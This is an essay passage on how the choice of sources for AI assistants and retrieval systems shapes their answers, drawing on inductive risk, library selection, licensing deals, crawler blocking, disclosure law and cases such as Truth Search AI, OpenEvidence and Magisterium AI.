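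A document's categories are part of its framing too. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that every category makes some things easy to see and others hard. For example, a standard list of nursing tasks showed managers work that hospitals had overlooked, but also made that work easier to monitor. Age bands had a similar effect on the screening guidance. Most earlier debate compared women in their forties with women in their fifties. Oeffinger and colleagues used five-year bands and found that the chance of developing breast cancer over the next five years was 0.6% at 40 to 44, 0.9% at 45 to 49 and 1.1% at 50 to 54. Women in their late forties now looked more like those in their early fifties, and 45 became a natural age to start screening. A curator makes a similar choice when labelling documents by topic or region,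 because a filter can find only the groups that have labels.

The fifth route is the amount of evidence that a claim needs before it gets in. Nine randomised trials together found 8% fewer breast cancer deaths among women who were 39 to 49, with a confidence interval from 25% fewer to 2% more. A curator who demands a clear result from randomised trials might leave out the claim that screening saves lives in this age group. Oeffinger and colleagues also admitted observational studies, including a Swedish comparison of counties that found 29% fewer deaths among women who attended screening in their forties. (Trials count everyone invited, including those who never come, which accounts for some of the gap.)

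Even one large trial can divide experts. British researchers assigned 160,921 women aged 39 to 41 either to yearly mammograms until 48 or to no screening until 50. They concluded that earlier screening saves lives with minimal extra overdiagnosis. Wise (2020), in *Breast cancer*, reported that critics called this conclusion misleading, partly because treatment had improved so much since the trial began in 1990.

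### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the problem behind that last route inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

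A simple formula, not Rudner's own, shows the effect. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the harm of accepting it if it is false, and b the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it does less expected harm when

p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the claim needs a probability above 50% to be accepted. If wrongly accepting it is nine times worse, it needs more than 90%. A curator might reasonably apply the lower threshold to a leaflet on removing coffee stains and the higher one to a leaflet on which medicines are safe in pregnancy. The curator can use evidence to estimate the probability, but has to judge how much harm each mistake would do.

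Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject claims, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability of 80% means accepting the claim that the probability is 80%, which also requires enough evidence. Isaac Levi answered in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) that scientists can commit themselves to shared standards of inference aimed at truth, without weighing the practical consequences of each mistake.

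The debate is still open for pure science. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. Curators are closer to these advisers than to Jeffrey's scientist, because they must either include or leave out a document that has an 80% chance of being right. The operator can rank it lower, but the retriever still either passes it on or doesn't.

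Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to decisions made long before anyone accepts a conclusion. In studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists had to decide which slides of rat livers showed tumours, and some slides were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous slides as tumours risks regulating the chemical too strictly, while not counting them risks exposing people to it. Published figures already reflect choices like this, so a curator can't avoid them by collecting only peer-reviewed numbers.

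### Selection and censorship

Librarians have long had to defend their choices of books. In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), Asheim, a librarian, asked how declining to buy James Joyce's *Ulysses* for a library differs from banning it at customs, since the reader goes without the book either way. Asheim argued that it is not enough to say a library controls only its own shelves, because in many towns it is the only real source of books. Limited money and space don't fully explain the difference either, because librarians also turn down books they could afford. And librarians' standards, such as the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing and the likely effect on readers, are so subjective that a censor could use them too.

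Asheim distinguished selectors from censors by how they apply those standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and judges it as a whole, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and will accept an isolated passage or something in the author's private life as grounds. Asheim also counted it as censorship when librarians reject a book because they expect trouble over it. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, Pinnell-Stevens applies the distinction to the internet and calls Asheim's essay the definitive statement on the subject.

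By this standard, the city librarian is censoring if she leaves out the councillor's column for fear of annoying the council, and selecting if she leaves it out because it gets the lending figures wrong. The distinction helps a curator examine her own reasons. It is less useful to a patron, who can't see those reasons and gets the same answer either way.

Asheim's preference for keeping material also needs some adjustment for an assistant. An unreliable book in a library misleads only the people who read it, and they can see who wrote it. An unreliable passage in a corpus can end up in anyone's answer, mixed with better passages. Curators therefore have good reason to be stricter than Asheim about accuracy, but not about viewpoint.

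### Can track record make the choice neutral?

Someone could accept all this and still think choosing sources is a technical job. We can score a weather forecaster by comparing forecasts with the weather, without asking about the forecaster's politics. We can also score publishers by how often their claims held up, how often they issued corrections, and how often other researchers got the same results. A curator who admits the sources with the best records applies one rule to everybody. If the resulting corpus favours one side of a dispute, the evidence may favour that side too, and adding weaker sources for the other side would create false balance. On questions of value, the assistant can report the figures and let the user decide.

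This argument is strong, and it holds for most of the sources a curator rejects. A site that says mammograms cause most breast cancers should fail on its record of accuracy, and people with very different values could confirm that it does. The argument is weaker when applied to the sources that pass.

A recommendation can't be checked against outcomes in the way a forecast can. The task force's estimate of 1.3 deaths prevented could prove too high or too low, but calling "Start at 40" wrong also requires a view of how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one death. All three bodies could publish accurate figures and still give the 42-year-old woman different answers.

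Even on plain factual claims, a source can err by reporting something false or by leaving out something true. Suppose two publishers are choosing from 100 true findings and 100 false ones. The cautious publisher reports 60 of the true findings and 2 of the false, so 97% of its reports are correct. The quicker one reports 90 of the true findings and 20 of the false, so 82% of its reports are correct. The cautious publisher is more accurate, but its readers miss 40 true findings, while the quicker publisher's readers miss 10. Which source is better depends on whether reporting a false finding does more damage than missing a true one.

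Sometimes a curator building an assistant can't include a document that would help because it doesn't exist yet. The British government is waiting for results from AgeX, a very large trial that offers some women an extra mammogram between the ages of 47 and 49. The University of Oxford has scheduled the first two reports on deaths for 2027–28 and 2032–33.

Reporting the figures and leaving the decision to the user is good practice, and on screening it would be better than reporting only a recommended age. But someone still has to choose the figures. The curator, or the document's author, must decide whether to count all false positives or only those that lead to a biopsy. An assistant could say that screening women in their forties cut breast cancer deaths by 8% in trials, that it prevents 1.3 deaths per 1,000 women, or that no trial has shown a difference in deaths from all causes. The US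 Preventive Services Task Force supports all three statements, but they give different impressions of how much screening helps.

None of this makes the choice of sources arbitrary. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do, but may not take the place of evidence. By this standard, a curator can require stronger proof before admitting a claim that could lead patients to stop treatment, but she shouldn't drop a sound study because she dislikes its result.

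Evidence also limits the range of defensible answers. No trial of breast cancer screening enrolled women younger than 39, and none of these bodies recommends routine mammograms at 25 for women at average risk. Selecting sources by track record can therefore reduce a large pool to a small one, but it offers no way to choose among the remaining good sources when they agree on the facts and disagree on what to do about them.

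### A test for curators

A curator can find many of these choices by swapping documents:

1. Take a question that users are likely to ask, and replace the source with another that meets the same standard of accuracy. If the answer doesn't change in substance or emphasis, the choice of source doesn't matter much.
2. If the answer changes, look for a fact that settles which source applies, such as a date, a place, a model number or a mistake in one of them.
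3. If no such fact turns up, ask whether a reasonable person who accepted the facts in both documents could prefer either answer. If so, picking one source is a value choice. The curator should include both or record the reason for leaving one out.

The test finds almost nothing in a dishwasher manual. If a user asks what error code E4 means, the manual and the technician's guide both say that the drain is blocked. If the manual for another model gives a different meaning, the model number shows which one applies. Occasionally, though, the sources do differ. If the user asks how to replace the pump, the manufacturer's manual might say to call an authorised engineer, while an independent guide explains how to do it at home. Choosing between them involves safety, cost and how free owners should be to repair their own things.

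Suppose a museum's catalogue lists a bronze statue as acquired in 1898, and a history written by the statue's original owners describes soldiers looting it the year before. The dates are consistent, and both accounts may be accurate. A visitor who asks the museum's AI assistant how the statue got there will be told either that the museum acquired it or that soldiers looted it, depending on which document the curator loaded.

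Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, contrast a question about the US corporate tax rate, which has one answer, with a question about what small business owners think of tax policy, which has many. The wording of a question is a poor guide to which kind it is. "When should I start having mammograms?" has more in common with the question about opinions, even though it sounds like the one about the tax rate, because the answer changes when the source documents are swapped.

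The test depends on the curator knowing which documents to swap in. A librarian who has never heard of the councillor's column can't swap it in. People who disagree with the curator are more likely to know what is missing, so it makes sense to let them suggest the replacements.

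## Who chooses the sources, and what do they have to disclose?

People who disagree with a curator can suggest missing documents only if they know something about what the corpus contains. Many assistants list the sources they used for each answer, but not the other documents they could have used or the ones the operator excluded in advance. To learn about those, users depend on what the operator discloses voluntarily or is legally required to disclose.

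### Truth Search AI

In August 2025 Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, began publicly testing a search tool called Truth Search AI. Perplexity, which runs its own search assistant, supplies the technology. Perplexity's business customers can limit a search to a list of sites they choose.

The news site Axios put the same seven questions to Truth Social and to Perplexity's public website at about the same time. Four were about Trump or the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, including whether he lost the 2020 election and which crimes he was convicted of. The other three were about what "Hunter Biden's laptop" refers to, whether Hillary Clinton was ever charged with a crime, and whether the new *Naked Gun* film is good.

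According to Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, Fox News was the most common source or the only one in all seven of Truth Social's answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's own site cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR and Politico. The two services had no sources in common, yet most of their answers were similar.

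Seven questions are enough to show that the two services drew on different sources, since an unrestricted search would be very unlikely to return Fox News every time on one site and never on the other. But seven is too few to measure how much the restriction changes the answers. Axios doesn't say how many answers counted as similar or how it judged them. Even if all seven pairs had matched, a tool whose answers differ on one question in five would still match on all seven 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

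The choice of questions matters too. Six of them are mostly about matters of public record, so Fox News and Politico should agree on the basic facts, and the model may have known many of those facts from training. None is about whether a policy is a good idea, the kind of question on which Yang and colleagues measured large shifts. The similar answers are therefore weak evidence that the sources don't matter.

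Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would be responsible for any limit on sources. Trump Media, which was suing Axios for defamation at the time, didn't reply to Axios's questions. It had mentioned no restriction when it announced the tool, and had promised that the tool would "exponentially increase the amount of information available" to users, according to a press release quoted in eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* (2025). eWeek also reports that a test by The Verge found the same few outlets, along with The Federalist, another conservative publication.

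Nobody has publicly confirmed that the restriction exists or given a reason for it. Users can see the citations, and someone who gets Fox News every time may well guess that the sources are restricted. But they can't tell whether the tool searched widely and chose Fox News or searched only Fox News.

The tool was still running in May 2026, but it kept crashing when the journalist Jem Bartholomew tried it for CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026). When it did answer a question about the latest news on the Iran war, all ten of its sources were from Fox News. That is only one question, but a reader would have had good reason to want a second outlet, because the president was conducting the war and also describing it on the same platform.

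In August 2026 Trump Media told investors that it would unwind much of its expansion into other industries and concentrate on Truth Social. Condon (2026) reports in *As Trump Media scraps some businesses, it's doubling down on Truth Social* that the company now sells fast access to the president's posts, and that its chief executive sees developers of large language models as potential customers. Trump Media could therefore supply source material to other companies' assistants as well as run its own.

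### Medical journals under licence

OpenEvidence, a search engine for doctors, restricts its sources on the principle that medical answers should rest on medical research, which most of its users would accept. It is free for doctors, and more than 40% of American physicians use it, according to *Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Integrate Peer-Reviewed Medical Research into Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026).

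Much of the best medical research sits behind paywalls, so OpenEvidence has bought access. In February 2025 it announced a multi-year agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (OpenEvidence, 2025). The agreement covers everything the journal and four sister publications have published since 1990, including images and video. OpenEvidence has a similar agreement with JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. In March 2026 it added more than 400 journals and textbooks from the publisher Wiley, along with the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of studies that pool evidence from many trials.

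The publishers have their own reasons for signing. David Sampson, who runs publishing at the *New England Journal*'s parent group, said it was crucial that the evidence it publishes inform clinical decisions. Pennic describes Wiley's approach as putting its content into tools physicians already use instead of building a competing one.

After the first two agreements, AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* reported an expert's concern that basing answers purely on two groups of journals raises new questions about bias. Editors choose what journals publish, and those at two American editorial offices might overlook the same diseases, patients and treatments.

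"Purely" overstates how closed the collection is. OpenEvidence says its tool chooses from millions of research papers, clinical guidelines, regulatory documents and reference works, and the Wiley agreement has since expanded the licensed part. A milder version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because a licence can give the retriever a whole article when it might otherwise have only the public abstract. At OpenAI's default settings, a 250-word abstract fits into one passage, while a 4,000-word article produces about thirteen. If the retriever had the full text of a licensed article arguing for starting mammograms at 40, but only the abstract of an unlicensed one arguing for 50, the first would have many more chances to match a doctor's question, even if nobody had preferred 40.

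Whether this happens in OpenEvidence depends on how the company splits and ranks its documents, which it doesn't disclose in any detail. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* introduces three labels the tool attaches to its references. "Highly Relevant" means the company's proprietary algorithm rated the evidence as directly usable for the question. "Top Journal" means a highly regarded journal published it, and "New Research" means it came out within the past year.

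A doctor learns more from these labels than from a bare citation. The labels also show a preference for new studies and famous journals, which other experts might not share, since a new study in a famous journal can be less reliable than an older review in an obscure one. But they apply only to sources the tool has cited, so a doctor can't learn from them which papers were narrowly excluded, how much weight prestige carries against relevance, or whether a reference comes from a partner that pays the company or is paid by it. The company's example of a top journal, the *New England Journal*, is also one of its content partners. The journal would deserve the label anyway, but a reader can't separate the effect of its reputation from that of the contract.

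### Do licensing deals change which news outlets appear?

General assistants have similar agreements with newspapers. By April 2026, rights holders and AI companies had signed about 280 licensing deals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI's partners include the Financial Times, Le Monde, the German publisher Axel Springer, and News Corp, whose deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million. If these contracts change which outlets an assistant cites, commercial negotiations help decide whose account of the news reaches the public.

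The most direct evidence comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked four AI tools 100 news questions written by an AI model and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that used each outlet.

| Tool | The Guardian | The BBC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58% | 0% |
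| Google Gemini | 53% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | not given | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | not given | 36% |

The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and ChatGPT used it far more often than it used any other outlet. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers and the Daily Mail in none. At first sight, the deal seems to have made the Guardian much more prominent.

Two other results count against that reading. The Guardian also came first on Google's Gemini. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that it supplied 37% of Gemini's links to publishers, compared with 27% of ChatGPT's. And the Sun appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers, even though its owner, News Corp, has a deal with OpenAI. The Guardian's website is free to read and covers many subjects, which could explain much of its success on both tools.

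The evidence that publishers can remove themselves is much stronger. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site, and it appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. It did appear in more than half of the AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. At the time of the study, a publisher could keep its pages out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but it couldn't keep them out of AI Overviews without losing visibility in search. Google ran both tools, so its opinion of the BBC's journalism is unlikely to explain the difference.

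Perplexity often cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawler. The BBC threatened legal action in 2025, and the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity replied that it respects publishers' instructions and had changed its contracts with outside crawling companies to make sure they do too.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar split among other models over 14 days. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, GPT-5 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet none. The paper attributes the gap at least as much to legal and technical restrictions as to the quality of the models' searches. It also reports that most of the models reached their correct answers through secondary sources. The BBC's reporting may therefore still reach users through outlets that repeat it, without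 the BBC's name or wording.

IPPR's study used only 100 questions, written by an AI model, and they may not resemble what people ask. With a sample that small, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, so 58% and 53% are effectively the same. IPPR also warns that the outlets a tool cites can change overnight. To isolate the effect of a contract, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after an outlet signed one, then compare the change with that of similar outlets that signed nothing. None of these studies did that. The AI companies could measure this effect from their own logs, but according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*, even the publishers negotiate without knowing how often an assistant uses their work.

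Small publishers are the least likely to get a deal, and IPPR worries that local newspapers will be locked out if licensed outlets do get more prominence. Its full report, *AI's got news for you*, accuses AI companies of making "invisible editorial choices". The phrase fits even if money doesn't influence the ranking. When an operator respects the BBC's refusal, as the law or good manners may require, ChatGPT users get the news without Britain's most widely used source and aren't told that it is missing.

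### Corpora with a declared viewpoint

Some operators announce their viewpoint. Magisterium AI, a chatbot about Catholicism, is named after the Latin term for the Church's teaching authority. Matthew Harvey Sanders launched it in 2023 through his company Longbeard. Its only sources are 27,000 documents connected to the Church, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), and the company claimed up to 100,000 monthly users.

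In National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI*, Father Baggot argues that restricting the database to official documents makes the tool much less likely to mislead people with bad sources. Sanders, quoted in USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*, says transparency is one of the design's first aims, so that users can see where each answer comes from.

A Catholic corpus is the right one for a question such as "What does the Church teach about baptism?" The person asking wants to know the Church's position, and adding Baptist or atheist documents would make the answer worse. Limiting the corpus to Catholic documents settles which tradition the answers represent, but somebody still has to choose which Catholic documents to include.

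Zagano (2025) tested that choice in *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* (Religion News Service) by asking the tool three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It answered that the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained as deacons. It also stated a theological claim about deacons as fact, citing two recent articles from a conservative academic journal. Zagano says that the claim is wrong and that the Church is still discussing whether to ordain women as deacons. She found that the tool presented Church teaching straightforwardly on some other subjects, including homosexuality and COVID-19 vaccines.

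Zagano takes a side on deacons, and one question is a small test, but a reader who disagrees with her about ordination could still accept her point about the sources. A journal article is one scholar's argument, and using it as a source in a tool named after the Church's teaching authority makes it seem more authoritative than it is. Zagano also complains that the tool missed the ordination of a deaconess in Zimbabwe in May 2024, and she suspects its makers of ignoring documents they dislike. This evidence is weaker, because the deaconess belongs to the Greek Orthodox Church and a collection of Catholic documents might leave her out for that reason alone.

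Theologians who view the tool more favorably see the same difficulty. China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) reports a talk in which Father Ang listed the work still to do: filtering the documents, adding sources beyond official Church texts, and ranking them by date and authority. A ranking by authority could have put a synod's final document above a journal article. It would also require Longbeard, a private company, to decide how much authority each kind of document has.

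Governments also disclose their source documents. In 2024, a research institute under China's internet regulator announced a chatbot with seven databases. Six dealt mostly with information technology, and the seventh held Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine named after the country's leader. Users could choose which categories of "knowledge bases" the chatbot should answer from, according to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*. According to the regulator's magazine, the "professionalism and authority of the corpus" would ensure that the answers were professional.

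News reports described the chatbot as trained on the doctrine, but a database that users can select when they ask a question sounds more like retrieval. The institute launched it for internal use, with no word on public release, so there are no outside tests of its answers. Unlike Truth Search AI, it lets users choose whether to use the Xi Jinping Thought database, so they know what kind of answer to expect and can ask again without it. The choice is limited, though, because the regulator also supplied most of the other databases.

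GOV.UK Chat similarly tells the public that it answers only from government guidance. Few people would object to that when asking how to renew a passport, but if they asked whether a benefit reform was fair, an answer based on the same guidance would give the government's case.

A declared viewpoint is usually less troubling than an undeclared one, because people can allow for it. A reader who knows that a tool uses only conservative outlets can check a second source for political questions but not for film times. Critics can also hold the operator to its description. Zagano's strongest point depends on Magisterium AI's promise to represent official teaching, and she could make that point because the tool cited the two articles. If Truth Social had described its tool as a guide to conservative media, Axios would have had much less to report.

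A declaration of sources usually describes the collection in a few words, but the choices that matter are often finer, such as whether a journal article counts as teaching. It can also make people trust an answer more, because "official" or "peer-reviewed" sounds like a guarantee, so a weak document in the collection does more harm than it would in an ordinary web search. Knowing which way a collection leans also doesn't tell a reader what is missing from a particular answer.

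People also need other chatbots to choose from. Longbeard offers a version of its tool to schools and parishes, where a pupil may not have chosen it. In China, students have to take classes on Xi Jinping Thought, and commercial chatbots often refuse political questions. A label on an official chatbot is of little use to someone whose alternatives are under the same restrictions.

Most operators could easily disclose what their corpus contains. The city library could put one line under its chat box: "Answers come only from the library's own website." A patron who asked why late fines ended would then know that the assistant had no access to anyone else's view, including the councillor's, and would know to look further. Disclosure wouldn't settle whether the column belongs in the corpus.

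### What the law requires

China, the United States and the European Union all have some rules about the sources AI systems use. These rules mainly cover training data, and none requires operators to publish a list of the documents or sites an assistant retrieves from.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Training data | Retrieval sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: national standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Must screen, mix and keep records of sources | No rules on sources, but rules on the content of answers |
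| United States: procurement memo M-26-04 | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Summaries of the model, system or data, given to the agency | Not listed, but an agency may ask about grounding and citations |
| European Union: AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Must publish a summary | Exempt unless the model learns from them |

**China.** In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first version of its rules, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The requirements for sources are easy to misread because they used the word "corpus", which the document defined as short for training data, so they did not apply to a grounding corpus. Providers had to sample each source before collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of its content was "illegal and unhealthy".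 They also had to use several sources for each language, combine foreign and domestic material, and exclude any information that Chinese law blocks.

Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It replaces "corpus" with "training data", defined as all data that serve directly as input for model training. It keeps the 5% threshold and the rule on mixing foreign and domestic sources, but its rules on sources no longer include the separate ban on blocked information.

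Chinese regulators can still influence which sources an assistant retrieves by testing its answers. Under the new standard, at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Assessors draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000. A provider whose assistant retrieved foreign news about the Tiananmen Square protests could fail the test, so it has a strong reason to restrict sources even though no rule on sources requires it to. Testing answers may be more effective than regulating documents, and it produces no public list of sources.

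Providers also have to tell users about the limitations of a service and give summary information on its models, algorithms and "other components". A retriever might count as a component, but the standard doesn't require providers to disclose what sources it uses. It is unclear how strictly regulators will apply these rules. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the editors doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

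Even when rules require balance, the government has a large say in what balance means. For example, China's interim measures on generative AI require developers to improve the "objectivity" of training data. Colville argues in *_China_Chatbot_15* that "objectivity" in Chinese law means whatever the Communist Party considers objective.

**The United States.** The American rules apply only to AI that the federal government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", and that December the Office of Management and Budget issued instructions for carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The instructions require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can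 easily find out about them.

Under that exception, a declared viewpoint is more acceptable than a hidden one. If a company sold an agency an assistant that searched only conservative or only progressive outlets, it could argue that publishing the allow-list made the judgment accessible to users. It would have a weaker case if it kept the list secret. But the memo doesn't discuss allow-lists, so choosing sources may not count as building in a judgment.

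Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more may ask what the developer did to affect the "factuality and grounding" of outputs, which instructions the system prompt contains, and whether the product can cite its sources. It may also ask a reseller about filters and other controls the reseller has added, which could plausibly include an allow-list. The answers go to the agency, and the memo gives the public no right to see them.

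The questions are also aimed at vendors, but for many government assistants the agency itself would choose the documents. If a federal housing agency loaded its own guidance into a purchased model, the vendor would have nothing to disclose about that guidance. Under the memo, an agency that develops its own model should document the training, evaluation, controls and user feedback, but the memo doesn't mention the documents that the model retrieves.

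Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its version in May. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. An agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, but violations are hard to notice if nobody outside the company knows what the assistant left out.

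**The European Union.** European law is the most explicit about retrieval, which it exempts. The AI Act obliges companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

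The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a summary must contain. The Commission reasons that because the Act refers to "training", companies need not report data that a model uses while it is running, such as in retrieval-augmented generation. This exemption does not apply if the model actively learns from the data. In a footnote, the Commission accepts that the influence of such data on outputs "may be significant" and invites companies to disclose it voluntarily.

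This provision requires a large developer to name the websites that make up the top 10% of everything it scraped for training, ranked by amount of content, although any one of them may have had a negligible effect on a given answer. It doesn't require an operator whose assistant can search only twelve sites to name any of them, even though all twelve directly affect what users read. The duty falls on the company that provides the model, which may not know what an operator has loaded into it.

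The law's purpose helps explain the contrast. The Commission wants the summary to help people with a legitimate interest exercise their rights, and it discusses copyright holders first. Copyright holders have no other way to find out whether a developer trained on their work, whereas a retrieved page often appears as a citation. Readers who want to know whether an assistant gives them a fair selection of sources need different information, and citations don't supply all of it.

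A disclosure duty designed for readers would apply to operators. Those using a closed corpus or an allow-list could comply easily, since the library's forty titles, for example, would fit on one page. Open web search has no fixed list, but an operator could still publish the outlets it blocks, the ones it pays, and the ones its assistant cites most often. IPPR proposes a similar measure for news, a standard "nutrition label" showing users how a tool selects its sources.

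Companies would probably object that their selection methods are trade secrets. The Commission took that concern seriously for training data and asks for less detail about licensed material. The objection is reasonable for a ranking formula like OpenEvidence's but weaker for an allow-list, because anyone who asks enough questions can work out much of the list from the citations.

Ordinary users might not act on disclosures about sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google's AI search tools. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news sources significantly affected which answers people preferred. Those users saw citations, not a description of what each tool could search, so a clear label might work better. But journalists, researchers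 and rival experts are the most likely to use a published list of sources. They could compare it with the documents they know about and report what is missing.

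## Does searching the open web avoid the choice?

An operator who doesn't want to choose sources can let the assistant search the whole web. The city library could do this by changing one setting. Librarians would then not have to decide whether to include the councillor's column, because the assistant could find it, along with the library's own statement and anything else published about late fines. OpenAI similarly told publishers in *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) that any website could choose to appear in its search tool.

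Even a thorough search reads only a few dozen pages out of billions. Which pages reach the answer depends on the search terms the model writes, how the search engine ranks results, which publishers block crawlers, and what the model chooses to cite.

### How the model searches

A model usually writes its own search queries, often several at once, rather than passing on the user's question word for word. For the question about late fines, it might search for "city library late fines official statement" or for "late fines vote councillors opposed". The first query would favour the library's page, while the second would favour the column. Most patrons would never know which query the model had used.

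ChatGPT increasingly targets particular kinds of site when it searches the web. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* reviews several recent analyses and finds that its queries often include the word "official" or the operator "site:". The operator limits a search to one domain, so adding "site:gov.uk" to a query has the same effect as an allow-list containing only that domain. In a batch of about 20 legal questions, every citation was to a .gov site.

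In *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026), Searchable, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, traced much of this change to a single night. Searchable reported that on 8 August the share of ChatGPT's queries with a "site:" operator jumped from 0.2% to 18%, and the number of pages it showed as consulted nearly doubled, to 22.5 per answer. The US Food and Drug Administration's share of those pages rose to 5.5 times its earlier level, while Wikipedia's fell by 44%. These figures come from the panel where ChatGPT displays its research, so Searchable can't rule out that ChatGPT had always worked this way and only began to show more of it. If the behaviour did change, users got a different selection of sources overnight without changing a setting.

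Some of the selection happens before the model has seen any results. In 8.9% of the answers with a "site:" query, that query came first, so the domain must have come from the user's question or from the model's training. The model can also guess the wrong domain. Search Engine Journal describes repeated searches of census.com for a start-up called Census, whose address is getcensus.com. Because census.com was for sale, anyone could have bought it and put material there for ChatGPT to find.

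The search engine then ranks the pages that match the query. ChatGPT has historically used Microsoft's Bing, and tests suggest that it also uses Google's results and its own index, so a user can't tell whose ranking applied. The query may also specify how recent a page should be. *ChatGPT new search language* found that ChatGPT's searches for brands on commercial questions all specified the last 30 days, which puts older pages at a disadvantage, even accurate ones.

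Few of the pages an assistant retrieves appear in its answer. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of 57 ChatGPT conversations from July 2026, in which the model retrieved 3,554 pages and used 110 of them, or 3.1%. The conversations came from one account and mostly concerned software, so the percentage could be quite different for politics or health.

### Refusals and paywalls

Publishers make some of the selection themselves by blocking AI companies' crawlers, as the BBC did before it disappeared from ChatGPT's answers. A website lists the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the big AI companies' crawlers mostly comply.

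Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, while 9.1% of the misinformation sites did.

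Many of these refusals concern only training. But between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites also refused ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages during a conversation, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. Suppose a search matches one page from each of ten reputable sites and two misinformation sites. If four of the reputable sites refuse the agent and both misinformation sites allow it, the share of available pages that come from misinformation sites rises from one in six to one in four, even though the ranking hasn't changed. The reputable sites were also generally more popular, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues point out that popular sites have more resources for managing crawlers. That might explain the gap, but users would still be affected by it.

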